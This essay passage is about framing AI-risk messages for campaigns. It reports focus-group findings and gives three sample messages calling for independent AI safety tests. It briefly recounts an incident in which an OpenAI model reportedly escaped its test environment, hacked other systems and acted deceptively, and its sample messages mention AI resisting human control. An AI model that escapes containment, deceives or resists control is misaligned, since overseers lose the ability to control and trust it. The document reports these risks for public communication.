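The best evidence for a layered message comes from the same research. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The message began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to emerging problems and then future catastrophes, and ended with specific policies.

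In the first round, people found the current problems believable but often doubted the catastrophes. For the second round, Engagious replaced the company heads' warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In this account, an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Several thought of films such as *The Terminator*, but the future risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

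A middle layer can therefore show how a familiar harm might lead to a distant catastrophe, which neither example can do alone. This can help people understand the risk as well as persuade them of it. Someone who knows that a real model has broken out of a test can more easily see how a more capable model might resist control.

Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable" but gives no figure and had no control group. The second round's message also acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The incident was probably important, but the groups can't show how much of the improvement it caused. Engagious also didn't compare the layered message with one about a single harm.

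A layered message takes longer to read, and people who stop early will get only its first layer. It may also make the path from present harms to catastrophe look more certain than it is. Participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wants their support may not need the later layers. Those layers are still useful to people who want to know why a policy is urgent, or whether it covers the risks that could matter most.

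### One account in three versions

Suppose a campaign group has room for 80 words to argue for independent safety tests for AI. Its full account covers a chatbot that makes things worse for a lonely teenager, voice-cloning fraud, wrong medical advice, harm from AI systems interacting with each other, and human-level AI that could escape control. It also covers experts' disagreement about when such AI will arrive.

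It could lead with one familiar harm:

> Some teenagers tell chatbots things they would never tell their parents. A chatbot trained to keep people talking may agree with a child who is in danger instead of urging them to get help. Families have already gone to court over deaths they blame on chatbots. Toys and medicines have to pass safety tests before children can use them, and AI should too. You can ask your representative to require independent safety tests before a company releases an AI system to the public.

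This version has room to explain how the harm happens, but it leaves out every other risk. A reader might reasonably be satisfied with a test that checks only how chatbots treat children, and would have no reason to expect tests for hacking or for resistance to being switched off.

It could lead with the worst case:

> AI companies are trying to build machines that outthink people at everything. Nobody knows how to make sure such machines would stay under human control. If they didn't, they could kill everyone on Earth. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of three leading AI companies have said that reducing this risk should be a global priority. You can ask your representative to require independent safety tests before a company releases an AI system to the public.

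This version makes the stakes clear, but it leaves out the harms that people already face and the disagreement among experts. Readers learn that machines could kill everyone, but not how likely that is or when it might happen. They also have to take the researchers' word for it, because the version doesn't explain why a machine would resist control.

Or it could show the layers:

> AI already hurts people. Fraudsters clone voices, and chatbots sometimes give wrong medical advice. As AI spreads, systems may also do harm by reacting to one another, even if each works properly. Later, AI as capable as people might resist our control, perhaps disastrously. Some forecasters expect such AI within a few years, others around 2050. Independent safety tests won't prevent all of this, but you can ask your representative to require them before a company releases an AI system to the public.

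Only this version covers all three kinds of interaction and includes the dispute about the date. To fit this in, it leaves out the teenager and gives each risk a sentence or less, so a reader who has never heard of pricing agents won't understand how systems that work properly can do harm together. The word "later" could also reassure someone who skips the sentence about dates.

With another 20 words, the group could replace the general sentence about interacting systems with an example of two shops whose pricing agents learn to keep prices high. It could also test all three versions on similar groups of people, ask each group to explain one of the risks in its own words, and count how many people in each contact their representative.
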